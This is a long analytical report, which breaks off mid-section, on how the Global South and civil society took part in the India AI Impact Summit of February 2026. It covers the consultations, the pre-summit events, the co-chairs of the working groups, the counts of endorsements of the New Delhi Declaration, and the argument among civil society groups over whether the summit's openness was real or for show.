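# Global South and civil society participation in the India AI Impact Summit

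## The summit and the consultations and events that led to it

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that the Indian government hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024 with Britain as co-chair, and France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair. India was the first host from the Global South, the usual name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The Global South is a political grouping with no agreed list of members.

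The summit series grew quickly and its focus changed. Carnegie India (2025), a think tank in New Delhi, counts 27 participating countries in 2023 and over a hundred in 2025. In a government statement published by NE Herald, officials described Bletchley Park as a summit about AI risks, Seoul as a turn to ethics and inclusion, and Paris as an attempt to put shared principles into practice. India focused on "impact", by which it meant measurable benefits from AI, especially in developing countries. In *Reframing Impact*, the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry, describes the same history as the dilution of what began as a safety summit. It adds that these gatherings were typically invite-only.

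The New Delhi summit differed on that last point. Members of the public could register, and for eight months beforehand the organisers asked outsiders for their views. Policy specialists call such a process multistakeholder because it includes governments, companies, academics and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions, charities and community bodies). There were many ways to take part, but people have since argued over whether taking part changed anything that the governments and their working groups wrote.

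### Host, dates and structure

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised the summit through its IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. MeitY first planned two days, 19 and 20 February. By October 2025 it was planning five, from 16 to 20 February, and it later added a sixth, 21 February. According to PIB's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a backgrounder from the government's press office, the five-day plan included an exhibition and panels every day, with a leaders' plenary and a roundtable of chief executives on 19 February.

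Two Sanskrit words run through the official documents. The three "sutras", or guiding principles, were People, Planet and Progress. The seven "chakras", which IndiaAI's *Background Note* glosses as centres of focused energy and action, were subjects for international cooperation, and each had a working group:

- Human Capital, on skills and the effect of AI on jobs
- Inclusion for Social Empowerment, on AI that works across languages, cultures and disabilities
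- Safe and Trusted AI, on tools for testing and governing AI systems
- Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency, on the energy and other resources that AI consumes
- Science, on AI in research and the gaps in research capacity between countries
- Democratizing AI Resources, on access to data, computing power and models
- AI for Economic Growth and Social Good, on spreading applications that already work in fields such as health and farming

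India chaired every group, with two other countries as co-chairs, and the groups prepared practical results for the summit to announce. At the end of the summit, the participating countries endorsed a non-binding text, the New Delhi Declaration. If outside advice had any effect, it would appear in the groups' results or in the declaration.

### The consultations of 2025

The public could first contribute through a comment page on MyGov, the Indian government's website for public participation, where MeitY collected suggestions from 6 to 30 June 2025. In MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), the ministry invited suggestions from citizens, students, researchers, startups, civil society and subject experts, and said their feedback would help shape the summit's themes, focus areas and "key deliverables". MyGov showed 645 submissions after the page had closed, which is consistent with the ministry's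 later figure of over 600.

The page accepted free text, and the submissions varied widely. One person wanted AI to draft court judgments so that the same evidence would stop producing different verdicts. Another wanted foreign AI companies to spend much of their Indian revenue on infrastructure in India until 2047. A third reported a fraud and asked for help. The count of 600 contributions is therefore a poor measure of how much usable advice MeitY received about an international summit.

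In the same month, MeitY held online stakeholder consultations, mainly for organisations rather than individuals, with one session each for international organisations, industry, startups, academia and civil society. At a later press briefing, whose text appears in The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*, MeitY said the consultations had involved more than 500 organisations and had shaped the themes of the working groups. MeitY's own count does not distinguish organisations that made detailed proposals from those that only listened.

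Brainstorming sessions abroad came next. The same briefing mentioned Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris, and Carnegie India adds Berlin and Cape Town. There were also sessions in Geneva and Bangkok. MeitY credited these sessions, too, with shaping the working groups' themes. They let people outside India comment while the agenda was still loose, though most of the cities are in rich countries.

### How a meeting became a pre-summit event

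From August 2025, the main channel for participation was pre-summit events, which other organisations hosted and IndiaAI affiliated to the summit on application. Under IndiaAI's *Call for Proposals*, government agencies, universities, multilateral bodies, companies, non-profits and professional associations from any country could apply, and IndiaAI encouraged joint bids across countries and sectors.

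Applicants filled in an online form with the event's venue, format, topics and conditions for attending. The event had to take place between 11 August 2025 and 31 January 2026, and IndiaAI did not allow fully virtual meetings. Reviewers assessed each proposal's link to the seven themes, the diversity of its participants, its originality, its likely effect (especially in or for the Global South) and the host's record. They considered proposals on a rolling basis and did not promise an answer before the planned date of the event.

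An approved host could use the summit's logo, though IndiaAI could revoke its affiliation if it broke the rules. Within seven days of the event, the host had to send IndiaAI photographs and a summary report in a set format. That report was the formal link between an event in Buenos Aires, for example, and the summit in New Delhi. IndiaAI said it wanted events to produce concrete recommendations that would "directly inform" the summit's deliberations. But under the terms, affiliation implied no endorsement of anyone's views, and nothing in a report placed any obligation on the Indian government. The terms set out the hosts' duties in detail and gave IndiaAI the right to publish the reports, but they included no procedure for passing recommendations to a working group or responding to them.

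Hosts also had to pay for the venue, travel, accommodation and interpretation. In exceptional cases IndiaAI would contribute up to 200,000 rupees for an event in India or 500,000 rupees for one abroad (very roughly $2,200 and $5,600). It paid only afterwards, against invoices, so a small community group would have had to find the whole sum first. This probably favoured hosts with budgets or sponsors, despite the call's stated preference for underrepresented voices.

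The hosts that came forward varied. ITIF's *Advancing Multilateral AI Partnerships* (2026) reports that the Center for Data Innovation and The Dialogue convened an official event in Washington on 20 January 2026, with Google as sponsor. New India Abroad's *San Francisco event sets stage for New Delhi AI summit* reports that India's consulate in San Francisco hosted one with two partner organisations. The Global Network Initiative obtained recognition for sessions in Buenos Aires and Cape Town. A count of events therefore does not distinguish between civil society workshops, industry-funded policy meetings and diplomacy by the Indian state, because the label covered all three.

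### How many events, and where

The official event totals rose through the winter but were not entirely consistent. One note from autumn 2025 gave both "over 50" and "more than 80" events. At the later press briefing, MeitY reported about 300, including 57 held abroad in more than 25 countries; Northeast Herald reported the same figures. On 2 February 2026, the news agency IANS, in *'India AI Impact Summit' attracts 35,000 registrations to date*, quoted a ministry statement that put the total at more than 500, from over 1,300 proposals.

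The ministry gave a slightly lower total at about the same time. On 3 February the government's National e-Governance Division posted *India AI Impact Summit Receives Phenomenal Global Response* (2026), a notice of a MeitY press conference. The ministry's secretary said there that nearly 480 events were complete, 83 of them in 30 countries abroad, and that more would follow until 10 February. The press conference may have taken place a few days before the notice, which could explain the difference. Neither total comes with a definition of what the ministry was counting.

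By the ministry's figures, about one event in five had taken place abroad at the time of the earlier briefing, and about one in six by the end, so most of the events added over the winter were in India. The events abroad include those in Washington and San Francisco as well as Buenos Aires, so not all of them were in the Global South.

India's states could contribute through regional AI conferences, which MeitY organised with state governments to collect examples of local AI use and policy suggestions, and to identify gaps in capacity. PIB lists eight conferences between October 2025 and January 2026. The ministry's secretary later spoke of seven, leaving out Telangana.

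### Chennai, New Delhi, New York and Cairo

Of the publicly described events, the Safe and Trusted AI conclave in Chennai had the closest tie to a working group. The IndiaAI Mission hosted it with the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university. According to an advance notice in LatestLY, the programme was to open on the evening of 10 December 2025 and continue on 11 December with a closed-door meeting of the Safe and Trusted AI working group. Balaraman Ravindran, the professor who chaired that group, was on the list of speakers and guests.

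The conclave's subject was how to put principles of AI safety into practice. The organisers wanted to discuss an "AI Safety Commons" for the Global South, a shared stock of datasets, tests and governance materials for countries without large safety institutes. MeitY said in advance that the conclusions would directly inform the summit's outcomes. It gave no attendance figure, but said its experts came from industry, academia, civil society and government. Participants were in the same place as the group drafting the results, which few other hosts could offer. However, the group's own meeting was closed, so attending the public panels did not give people a role in the drafting.

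Carnegie India held its Innovation Dialogue in New Delhi on the same two days, 10 and 11 December, in partnership with India's Ministry of External Affairs. The Dialogue was about what AI does for people in healthcare, agriculture and education, and Carnegie India hoped that the working groups' results would include some of the ideas. The audience included civil society representatives and scholars as well as officials and companies. As in Chennai, the closed discussion was much smaller than the public audience, with over 200 people taking part in the closed sessions and over 1,200 following the public ones online or in person.

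The Observer Research Foundation, another Indian think tank, ran 22 events between August 2025 and January 2026, all listed in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026). Eight were in India and fourteen abroad. If the ministry counted all fourteen, the foundation and its partners ran about a sixth of the 83 international events. Seven of the fourteen were in Europe or the United States, four in Africa, three in the Gulf states and none in Latin America.

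The foundation held two of its events in New York on 24 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, in partnership with the Reliance Foundation and the UN's office in India. Ministers and senior UN officials discussed how aid, trade and technology could help reach the UN's development goals. Speakers presented India's digital public infrastructure (shared state-backed systems for services such as identity and payments) as a model for other developing countries. AI was one of several topics, and the events were as much Indian diplomacy as consultation about the AI summit.

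The Cairo meeting was closer to a real consultation because it produced specific requests. The foundation and the Egyptian Centre for Economic Studies held a roundtable there on 3 November 2025 on what to expect from the summit. Participants asked for a Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund, both to support AI development in the Global South and to keep wealthy countries and established firms from monopolising computing power and the largest models. They also proposed a regional alliance for the Middle East and North Africa that would pool energy, talent, data and industrial capacity. Yadav and colleagues expected the insights from all 22 events to contribute to the leaders' declaration. They give no attendance figures for either city, but Cairo is a better test of influence than most of these meetings because one can check whether the declaration includes the funds requested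 there.

### Working groups, summit sessions and open registration

The working groups met in person and online while the events went on. The public could send them comments through short web forms, such as the one on IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth* page, which invited perspectives, suggestions and expertise. In principle, this was the most direct way to contribute, since the comments were meant for the groups.

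Organisations could also apply to host a session at the summit. IndiaAI's *Call for Proposals Organizing Events at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* was open from 15 October to 15 November 2025 to much the same kinds of applicant as before, and each could submit one proposal. IndiaAI provided a room for 100 to 3,000 people, and the host paid for speakers' travel, technical equipment and interpretation. Hosts had to send weekly progress updates, and IndiaAI could move or cancel a session even after confirming it. PIB reported over 700 proposals by 21 January, and the ministry expected around 500 sessions. These sessions were also meant to inform the summit's deliberations, but they took place in the week when the governments were due to finish, which left little time to include anything said in them in a text.

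The last channel was individual registration through the summit's website and mobile app. Registrants could attend the exhibition and sessions but had no formal role in the negotiations. IANS reported 35,000 registrations on 2 February. By the opening day, 16 February, there were more than 250,000, according to Republic's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Registers Over 2.5 Lakh Participants* (2026). The National e-Governance Division's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* later put in-person attendance at about 600,000, though this figure may count people who came on several days more than once. The venue was closed to the public only on 19 February, when the leaders held their plenary.

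## India's case that the summit gave the Global South a voice

Indian officials argued that a few countries and companies dominate both AI and the discussion of its rules, and that a summit in a developing country could begin to correct this. Jitin Prasada, India's minister of state for electronics and information technology, made the case on 16 December 2025 at UN headquarters in New York, where the Indian and French missions held an event to introduce the summit. According to Daily Excelsior's *AI Summit in New Delhi platform for Global South* (2025), he said that emerging and developing economies will account for most AI users, data and real-world uses, so their needs and constraints should shape AI everywhere.

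At the same event, Amandeep Singh Gill, UN Secretary-General António Guterres's envoy on technology, recalled that Guterres had noted in 2020 that developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums on AI. Five years later, a developing country was about to host the summit.

In his summit speech on 19 February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that AI must not reduce people to data points or raw material. He said it must be democratised and become a means of inclusion, "especially across the Global South" (PMIndia, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). CIOL (2026), an Indian technology publication, reports that he also called the summit a proud moment for India and the Global South. The French development agency AFD quotes India's ambassador to France, Sanjeev Singla, as saying that the Global South must be "a co-creator of AI, not just a user".

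On this view, developing countries would choose different priorities if they set the agenda. The first is access to computing power. According to an official statement in Eastern Mirror's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratisation of AI*, democratisation depends on fair and affordable access to data, computing power and digital infrastructure. The second is efficiency, because resources are scarce. IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* page describes AI that needs large amounts of energy and water as unviable in many parts of the Global South, and recommends smaller, more efficient models. The third is support for local languages. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, a pre-summit post on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that India has 22 official languages and thousands of dialects, so anything it deploys nationally has to work in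 many of them. The post also questions the term "Global South" because it puts very different countries in one category.

It is hard to dispute that developing countries have had too little say over AI. But while a summit in New Delhi automatically gives India a voice, other developing countries such as Kenya or Bolivia gain one only if they help set the agenda, attend, and get some of what they want.

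### The agenda and the co-chairs

MeitY's consultation slides of May 2025 listed "AI for Global South" as one of four tracks. None of the final seven working groups has that name, but this is weak evidence that interest declined, since skills, inclusion and access to resources all became subjects of working groups.

The choice of co-chairs is better evidence for India's case. Eight of the fourteen co-chair countries belong to the Global South, counting the United Arab Emirates but not Singapore. Four of them, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are African. Egypt and Kenya co-chaired the group on Democratizing AI Resources, the part of the agenda where countries are most unequal. The New Times' *Rwanda, India push for AI for public good* reports Rwanda's role in the Human Capital group, and IndiaAI lists Indonesia and the Netherlands as co-chairs for economic growth and social good. IDRC, a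 public body that funds research in developing countries, filled Canada's place in the Science group.

One of the eight is doubtful. IndiaAI's background note named both the UAE and France for the group on resilience and efficiency, but the group's own page names only France.

Saurabh Garg, who chaired the resources group for India, told the Carnegie Endowment that country representatives worked in the group with academic institutions and "knowledge partners". PIB reported that over 100 countries had engaged through the seven groups. Developing countries therefore had a much larger formal role in the preparations than a guest list of heads of state would suggest. But neither the titles nor the number of countries shows who drafted what.

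### How many countries came, and how many endorsed

Delegations came from more than 100 countries, with 22 heads of state or government among them, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India. Fewer governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and the published totals disagree. Most of the disagreement comes from counting on different days and from counting organisations as countries:

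- On 21 February, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced 88 endorsements. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives his breakdown: 86 countries and two international organisations.
- A slightly later list, on the page Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 entries and includes Bangladesh.
- By 24 February, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports.
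- The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) adds Colombia and has 92 entries.

In the final count, therefore, 90 countries endorsed the text, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural development. Statements that 92 countries endorsed it overstate the number by two.

This was still far more than at any earlier summit. The figures below for the first three summits come from Singh and colleagues, except the one for Seoul, where they count nine countries but name ten.

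| Summit | Endorsed the main declaration | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | India, China, Brazil, South Africa |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina |

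How many of the 90 endorsers are from the Global South depends on the definition. About 45 are if one includes China, the Gulf states and Central Asia but not Singapore. Another 36 are European, including every EU member. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* gives a split of 75% South and 35% North, which cannot be right because it adds up to 110%. Half is a fairer description. The Global South had many more places on the list than in Seoul, where almost every endorsing country was rich, but it did not dominate.

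Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, credits India with directly challenging the narrow agendas of earlier summits and winning support from a more representative group of countries. But it calls the declaration's governance commitments minimal and regrets that the summit produced no new coalition of middle powers, whereas Paris had produced one on environmental sustainability. The weak commitments probably helped to win the broad support, because a text that obliges nobody to do anything is easy to endorse. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, both signed this one.

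### African and Latin American participation

Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, challenges India's claim, describing a "stark representation gap" for Africa. She counts two African heads of state at the summit, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. If Singh and colleagues' total of 22 leaders is right, about one in eleven came from Africa. She adds that African civil society, academics and business leaders played little part, and interprets the low number of African endorsements as a sign of poor consultation or of an agenda that did not match Africa's priorities.

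She counts 11 African endorsements, but the official list has 12: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. She also treats 92 as the number of countries that attended, when it is the number of entries on that list. Her point still holds, since 12 is less than a quarter of Africa's 54 countries.

The absences from the list of endorsers matter more than the total. Nigeria co-chaired a working group but did not endorse the New Delhi declaration. South Africa, where organisations held several pre-summit events, and Togo, which sent a minister, are also missing from the list. So is the African Union Commission, which had endorsed the Paris statement a year earlier. Singh and colleagues report that all four African co-chairs' groups produced results, so African governments seem to have been more involved in the preparations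 than in the final week.

Lack of consultation is one possible explanation, but there are others. Nalwoga herself mentions that African governments have little money for regular attendance at global meetings and coordinate poorly with companies and civil society. Some governments may have needed more time to clear the text, since four countries joined after the closing day, though none was African. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a participant who found almost no Chinese presence because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year. China still endorsed the declaration, so a small delegation does not always mean that a government objects.

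Latin America was more visible. The leaders of Brazil and Bolivia came in person, and 13 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed the declaration, three of them after the summit had ended. Argentina did not endorse it, even though Buenos Aires had hosted an official pre-summit session. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was in the hall for Modi's speech and Brazil endorsed the text, but neither fact shows that Brazil's own approach to AI influenced the outcome. The declaration's preference for "industry-led voluntary measures" also offers little to any country that wanted binding rules.

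### What happened to the Southern priorities

Supporters of the summit mainly point to its agenda. In May 2026 the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, published a policy brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and a staff member named Danish, who give their own views and not the organisation's. They argue that the New Delhi summit showed how developing countries' concerns can be central to a global discussion of AI. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India go further and expect later hosts to find this change of direction hard to reverse. Their judgement carries a little less weight than an outsider's because Carnegie India held a conference in December in partnership with India's foreign ministry.

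The declaration gives this view some support. In its section on democratising AI resources, governments recognise the importance of affordable access for all countries. But the section only "takes note" of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is voluntary and non-binding. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and organisations that have endorsed the charter. The declaration specifies no amount of money or computing power and sets no deadline. Guterres called in New Delhi for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, but the governments did not include it in the declaration.

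The text is also surprisingly general, given that India presented it as a Southern achievement. It does not contain the phrases "Global South" or "developing countries", and it does not mention languages. In a separate set of voluntary commitments, thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, promised to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. According to the South Centre brief, the companies are to report their progress through an existing voluntary framework.

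Narayanan and Danish argue more convincingly that the summit's location helped. The UN was preparing its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, and held a consultation for it alongside the summit. Many representatives of developing and least developed countries could take part because they were already in New Delhi. The first two Dialogues are to take place in Geneva and New York, which present visa and travel problems for the same people, so the brief recommends a Southern host for the third. The benefit is modest, but it follows directly from the summit's location. Even these supporters ask for money and technical help to back up representation, and want future work to go "beyond the symbolism" of a Southern venue.

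### India's own interests

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that India used the Global South's name to raise its own standing and attract investment. The sceptic could point to Modi's messages from the inauguration, collected in PMIndia's *PM shares the glimpses of inauguration of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which included "Design and Develop in India", followed by a call to deliver to the world. At an official pre-summit event in October 2025, Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. Singh and colleagues put the investment announcements connected with the summit at over $200 billion, and report that India set a target of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, by the end of 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week big on investment and thinner on binding commitments, and said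 that some who had hoped for a real shift in global AI governance left with mixed feelings.

Indian strategists were open about the national interest. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a paper from the New Delhi defence research institute MP-IDSA, recommended both fair participation for all stakeholders and outcomes that fit India's strategic interests.

The reply is that the two aims can coincide, because a speech system that works for Indian farmers with cheap phones and poor connections is a better starting point for rural Kenya than one designed for California. Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*, a summary of a summit session, reports that MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, announced a commitment to make India's AI infrastructure and models available to other Global South countries. At the same session, Shikoh Gitau, from Kenya, spoke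 of a "collaboration tax", meaning the effort it takes to work together.

The reply is convincing for languages and low-cost applications, where a tool developed in one country can be adapted in another. It is weaker for investment, because a data centre in Visakhapatnam increases computing power in India but helps Rwanda or Bolivia only if India lets them use it at a price they can afford. Krishnan's promise and the Global AI Impact Commons are therefore the parts of India's case most worth following up. The Commons is a platform for copying successful uses of AI across borders, and Singh and colleagues think it could end up little used, like many other well-meant international initiatives.

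### The theme at the UN since the summit

India made this case again at the first UN Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Minister of State for External Affairs Kirti Vardhan Singh said there that the Global South could take part meaningfully only once the world had closed "glaring capacity gaps". The news agency ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026) reports that he also called the UN the appropriate place to reach consensus on AI governance.

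In September, seven months after the New Delhi summit, India's External Affairs Minister S. Jaishankar still treated the Global South's exclusion as an unsolved problem when he chaired a meeting of Global South countries in New York during the UN General Assembly. Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) reported his warning about AI. Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026) reported his call to include the Global South more fully in AI governance at a time when world leaders wanted stronger oversight of the most advanced models. His complaint in The New Indian Express' *Global South in front row of global crisis, back row of decision-making* (2026) was about world affairs in general.

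On 26 September Jaishankar told the General Assembly that each nation has the right to shape its own AI ecosystem, as Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports. He mentioned the February summit and said that India would make AI part of its partnerships with the Global South. The emphasis had moved somewhat from shared access to national choice, which means most to countries that can afford to build models. In the same debate, Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, raised the problem facing countries that cannot. According to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026), he said that the Global South could not simply become a place for data centres while others made the decisions about AI, and that developing countries should not bear the strain on their water, energy and land while the main profits went elsewhere.

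## Civil society and academic groups, inside the summit and against it

Civil society groups and academics disagreed about what to do with the opportunities to participate that India gave them. Some used every one and pressed for more. Others thought the openness was for show and that their presence would mainly help governments and companies look accountable. The camps overlapped, since several of the sharpest critics also came to New Delhi and held events there.

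### The case for using the openings

Part of the argument for attending is that corporate claims go unchallenged when civil society is not engaged. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) give this warning in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings Institution commentary, even though they are critical of the summit. Their example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said at the summit that humans also take a lot of energy to train, playing down AI's energy use. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Davison (2026), in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, that people with time and resources have dominated past efforts to set standards, which has tended to exclude experts from the Global South. If she is right, groups that stay away leave those same people to set the standards.

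The best-documented attempt to act on this argument was Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI). The project is run by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include technology companies, academics and human rights groups. According to GNI's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*, the project began talking to Indian officials in March 2025, eleven months before the summit, to persuade them to leave room for civil society and academics.

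MAP-AI then held seven pre-summit events between June and December 2025, in Oslo, Buenos Aires, Cape Town, New Delhi, Geneva and (twice) Barcelona. The Indian government accredited four of them. More than half of the seven were in Europe, which is surprising for a project meant to strengthen the "Global Majority", the term many civil society groups prefer for roughly the same countries as the Global South. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* mentions that several of the events were part of larger conferences, such as the Internet Governance Forum in Oslo. That probably explains the locations, since many of the people MAP-AI wanted to involve would already have been there.

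The project also paid for 52 civil society leaders, mostly from Global Majority countries, to come to New Delhi. It held two full days of events for them and others. The first, on 16 February, was a forum for close to 300 people from civil society, universities and funders, without companies or governments. The second, on 17 February, was an official satellite event of the summit and attracted more than 400 people from over 55 countries.

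GNI's breakdown of the second day covers about 360 of the participants by sector and about 320 by region. Civil society was the largest group, at 40%, but 46 people came from governments and 37 from companies. About three in five participants came from Africa, Latin America or Asia, although more came from North America (22%) than from Africa (18%). GNI has companies as members and deliberately works with them, and Google and Amazon were among the sponsors. Their sponsorship may bother people who worry about corporate influence over AI policy.

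GNI believes that its contact with officials made them more open to civil society, and cites the official status of its events as one result. This is plausible, but it is the project's own assessment, and IndiaAI affiliated hundreds of other events too. GNI also calls its 16 February forum the largest gathering focused on civil society alongside the summit, which is an achievement for the organisers. But it adds that the conversations there were largely absent from the main proceedings, which supports the critics.

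### IT for Change and the researchers

IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on technology and social justice, took a similar approach with a more critical agenda. It held a roundtable on cultural rights on 17 February and another, "AI Governance from the South", the next day. More than 40 civil society organisations, researchers and policy specialists attended the second, where they tried to agree on minimum political, economic and ecological conditions for building AI, so that the debate would cover more than harmful uses. IT for Change also worked with the Australian government and two other partners to organise a closed 90-minute discussion of digital public infrastructure. Its staff spoke at the MAP-AI convening and on several other panels, and it joined consultations with three of the working groups.

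Both roundtables and the MAP-AI panel where IT for Change spoke took place at the India International Centre, a conference and cultural centre in New Delhi. The ministers and chief executives were mostly at Bharat Mandapam, the summit's main venue.

Academics had a place at the summit venue, Bharat Mandapam. The IndiaAI Mission held the Research Symposium on AI and its Impact there on 18 February, with the technical university IIIT Hyderabad as "knowledge partner", according to Embassy of India, Manila's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. IANS reported, from a ministry statement, that researchers had made more than 250 submissions and that the symposium would feature 60 posters, with 30 for a Global South track, 15 for an Indian track and 15 for students. That is roughly one poster for every four submissions, but the ministry did not break down submissions by track, so the acceptance rate for the Global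 South track is unknown.

IndiaAI's *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact, 2026*, the official call, limited that track to researchers in the Global South, including India, who had a paper accepted by a top AI conference in 2024 or 2025. This is a sensible filter for quality, but it selects people who have already succeeded in the existing system. It would exclude, for example, a lawyer in Nairobi who studies welfare algorithms but publishes in law journals. IIIT Bangalore's *Publication Lounge* (2026) describes one of the papers shown, which was about extracting hidden database queries. The paper had won a runner-up award at its conference, but it has no obvious connection to AI's impact on society. The showcase gave Southern computer scientists some visibility but was much less useful to Southern scholars of AI policy.

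The Indian research group Aapti Institute and the British organisation Connected by Data ran a separate event alongside the summit for research on public participation, the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium. An attendee writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute wished the symposium could stop being a fringe event, but also saw value in politely ignoring the hype at the main summit.

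### The case that openness was display

A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether civil society should engage with it. The institute argued that campaigns to hold the AI industry to account are strongest at the national level, or very locally for data centres, so a global summit could distract from better organising. It also described the organisation of these summits as opaque and their channels for participation as often a box-ticking exercise. Its deeper worry was that the voluntary commitments companies make at a summit look like progress to the public but cannot be enforced, so the companies can carry on as before.

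AI Now did not conclude that groups should stay away. It pointed out that critics had used the themes of earlier summits against their hosts. Britain's focus on future catastrophes in 2023, for instance, had provoked a debate about the harm AI was already doing. India's talk of democratisation might offer a similar chance. AI Now therefore prepared a series of conversations with critics of the industry. On the evening of 19 February it hosted a discussion at the India International Centre with Aapti and the digital rights organisation Access Now. Access Now advertised the discussion as a step away from the formal agenda, and returned to that agenda the next afternoon with a session on AI and cybersecurity. For most of these groups, the choice was how to divide their effort between the official programme and their own events.

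Amnesty International was harsher. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, published as the summit ended, senior director Erika Guevara Rosas said that strong engagement of civil society and affected communities on rights concerns had been "woefully absent from the start". She called the summits largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding protections, and contrasted the language in New Delhi with the use of AI in India. Amnesty had earlier documented an automated system that excluded thousands of people from welfare in the state of Telangana, and the use of facial recognition in Hyderabad.

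Amnesty's verdict is wrong about attendance, because hundreds of civil society people were in New Delhi and some ran official sessions. It is stronger as a statement about rights and the people these systems affect. A policy expert's place on a panel does little for someone who has lost a food ration because of a faulty algorithm, and the official attendance figures do not identify such people.

### Who organised the 793 events

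The only attempt to measure who controlled the programme came from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. The day before the summit opened, its founding director published *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), which counted 793 public events and classified them by organiser. Government bodies, including MeitY, the IndiaAI Mission and the IT departments of states such as Goa, Odisha and Telangana, were involved in organising about 40%. Multinational companies, AI startups, industry associations and chambers of commerce accounted for another 35%. That leaves about a quarter, or roughly 200 events, for universities, think tanks, international organisations and civil society together.

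IndiaAI had encouraged joint bids, but Gupta does not explain how he classified joint events. A panel run by a ministry and a charity could count as governmental or as civil society. Events run by India's public universities could also count as either, since he mentions "aligned technical and academic institutions" as part of the government's side. It is also unclear which events the total covers. Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, credits the analysis to the foundation and says it included side events as well as the official programme. That would explain why the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) gives a lower figure of just over 500 sessions. If so, the percentages describe the whole week and could be quite different for the main venue.

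Gupta also did what he calls a "rough keyword analysis". He found words such as "innovation", "growth", "productivity" and "scale" throughout the agenda, while "human rights", "accountability", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries. He gives no counts, and the comparison is uneven because he reports on the first set of words across the agenda but on the second only for the plenaries. Titles are also a poor guide to content. Access Now's official session was about privacy, encryption and AI that respects rights, but its title, "The AI-Cyber Nexus", and its subtitle about security, trust and governance contain none of the rights words on Gupta's list.

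The broad pattern is still believable, because hosts had to cover their own costs. But a count of sessions only shows who had a platform, and power over a summit depends more on who meets the leaders and who drafts the text. Civil society could have run half of the 793 events and still had no influence on the declaration. Nor is it strange for a government to organise 40% of the events at its own summit, and nobody has published a comparable count for Paris that would show whether India's share was high.

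Gupta's better argument is about the programme and does not depend on the numbers. National leaders had a plenary and chief executives had a roundtable, but he points out that labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no event of similar rank, such as a "Civil Society Plenary" with access to heads of state. He argues that this treated multinational companies as the equals of governments and let them negotiate the rules for AI directly with states.

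### Open registration and the closed day

India's strongest answer to the criticism that the summit was for show is that anyone could attend. In a summit booklet, PIB called the event a public moment rather than a closed-room conversation. The National e-Governance Division reports about 600,000 in-person attendees and over 900,000 online views.

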